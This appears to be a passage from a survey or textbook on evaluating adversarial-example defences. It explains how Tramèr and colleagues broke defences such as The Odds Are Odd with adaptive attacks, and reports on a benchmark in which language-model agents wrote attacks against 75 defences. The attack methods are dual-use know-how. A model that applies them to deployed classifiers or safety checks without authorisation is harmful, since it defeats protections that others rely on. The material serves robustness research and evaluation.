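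k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so tiny changes to the picture make the loss jump. Its designers did this on purpose to make gradients useless. The model is not random, but averaging over noisy copies smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. On the Max-Mahalanobis defence, the correct logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which looks like the worked case above. Dividing the logits lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, and the attack needed a loss that matched the way the defence chooses its label.

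Raising the true-label loss can be the wrong aim. A defence called The Odds Are Odd rejects a picture if small random noise changes its logits in an unusual way. It is built to catch PGD pictures, about which the classifier is abnormally confident, so it would also be suited to catching pictures from a two-stage attack that maximises confidence. It can detect minimum-change pictures too, because noise easily changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture from another class and used PGD to make the attacked picture's logits match that picture's, averaging over the noise. The classifier mislabelled every attacked picture and the detector caught none, although The Odds Are Odd had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

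Every fixed attack assumes something about the model, such as that its gradients are informative or that a higher loss makes an error more likely. A defence can make that assumption false, deliberately or by accident, without removing the model's errors. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their results are strong evidence against relying on an unchanged attack, but weaker evidence against relying on software that can examine a defence and revise its own attack.

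Where feasible, a mathematical proof can settle whether a model is robust or an attack has failed. Lee and Chandrakasan tested their attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained to make such proofs easier, which had a proven minimum robust accuracy of 22.40% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 23.49% and their corrected version reduced it to 22.86%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 22.40% and 22.86%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where available, but note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and that these networks are usually much less robust than the best unproven defences appear to be.

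### Evaluation by AI agents

An AI agent, here a language model that can write and run code, is one way to automate an adaptive attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to produce adversarial pictures. Of the defences, 24 were tidy versions written for a self-study course, and 51 came from researchers' own code or other people's reimplementations. An attack counted as a success if it reduced accuracy to less than half that on unaltered pictures.

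Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences but only 6 of the 51 from research code. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 13 of the course defences and 11 of those from research code. These counts date from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. The difference between the two sets still shows why a score on tidy exercises is a poor predictor of performance on real defences.

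The agents worked in four stages, which resemble a two-stage attack preceded by two stages of preparation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the classifier running for 31 of the 51 research defences, made it differentiable for 22, took an FGSM step for 13 and extended that to PGD for 11. Most of its failures therefore came before the first attack step. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

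In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable part with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values. The code ran and returned nonzero values, but they were unrelated to the direction that would cause an error. The FGSM stage exposed this fault, which a check for missing gradients would not have caught. When FGSM worked but PGD failed, the cause was misleading gradients, and the agents never found the right fix. The 11 successes show that software can do some of the adaptation that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed a person, but the early-2025 agents were weakest on the defences where adaptation matters most.
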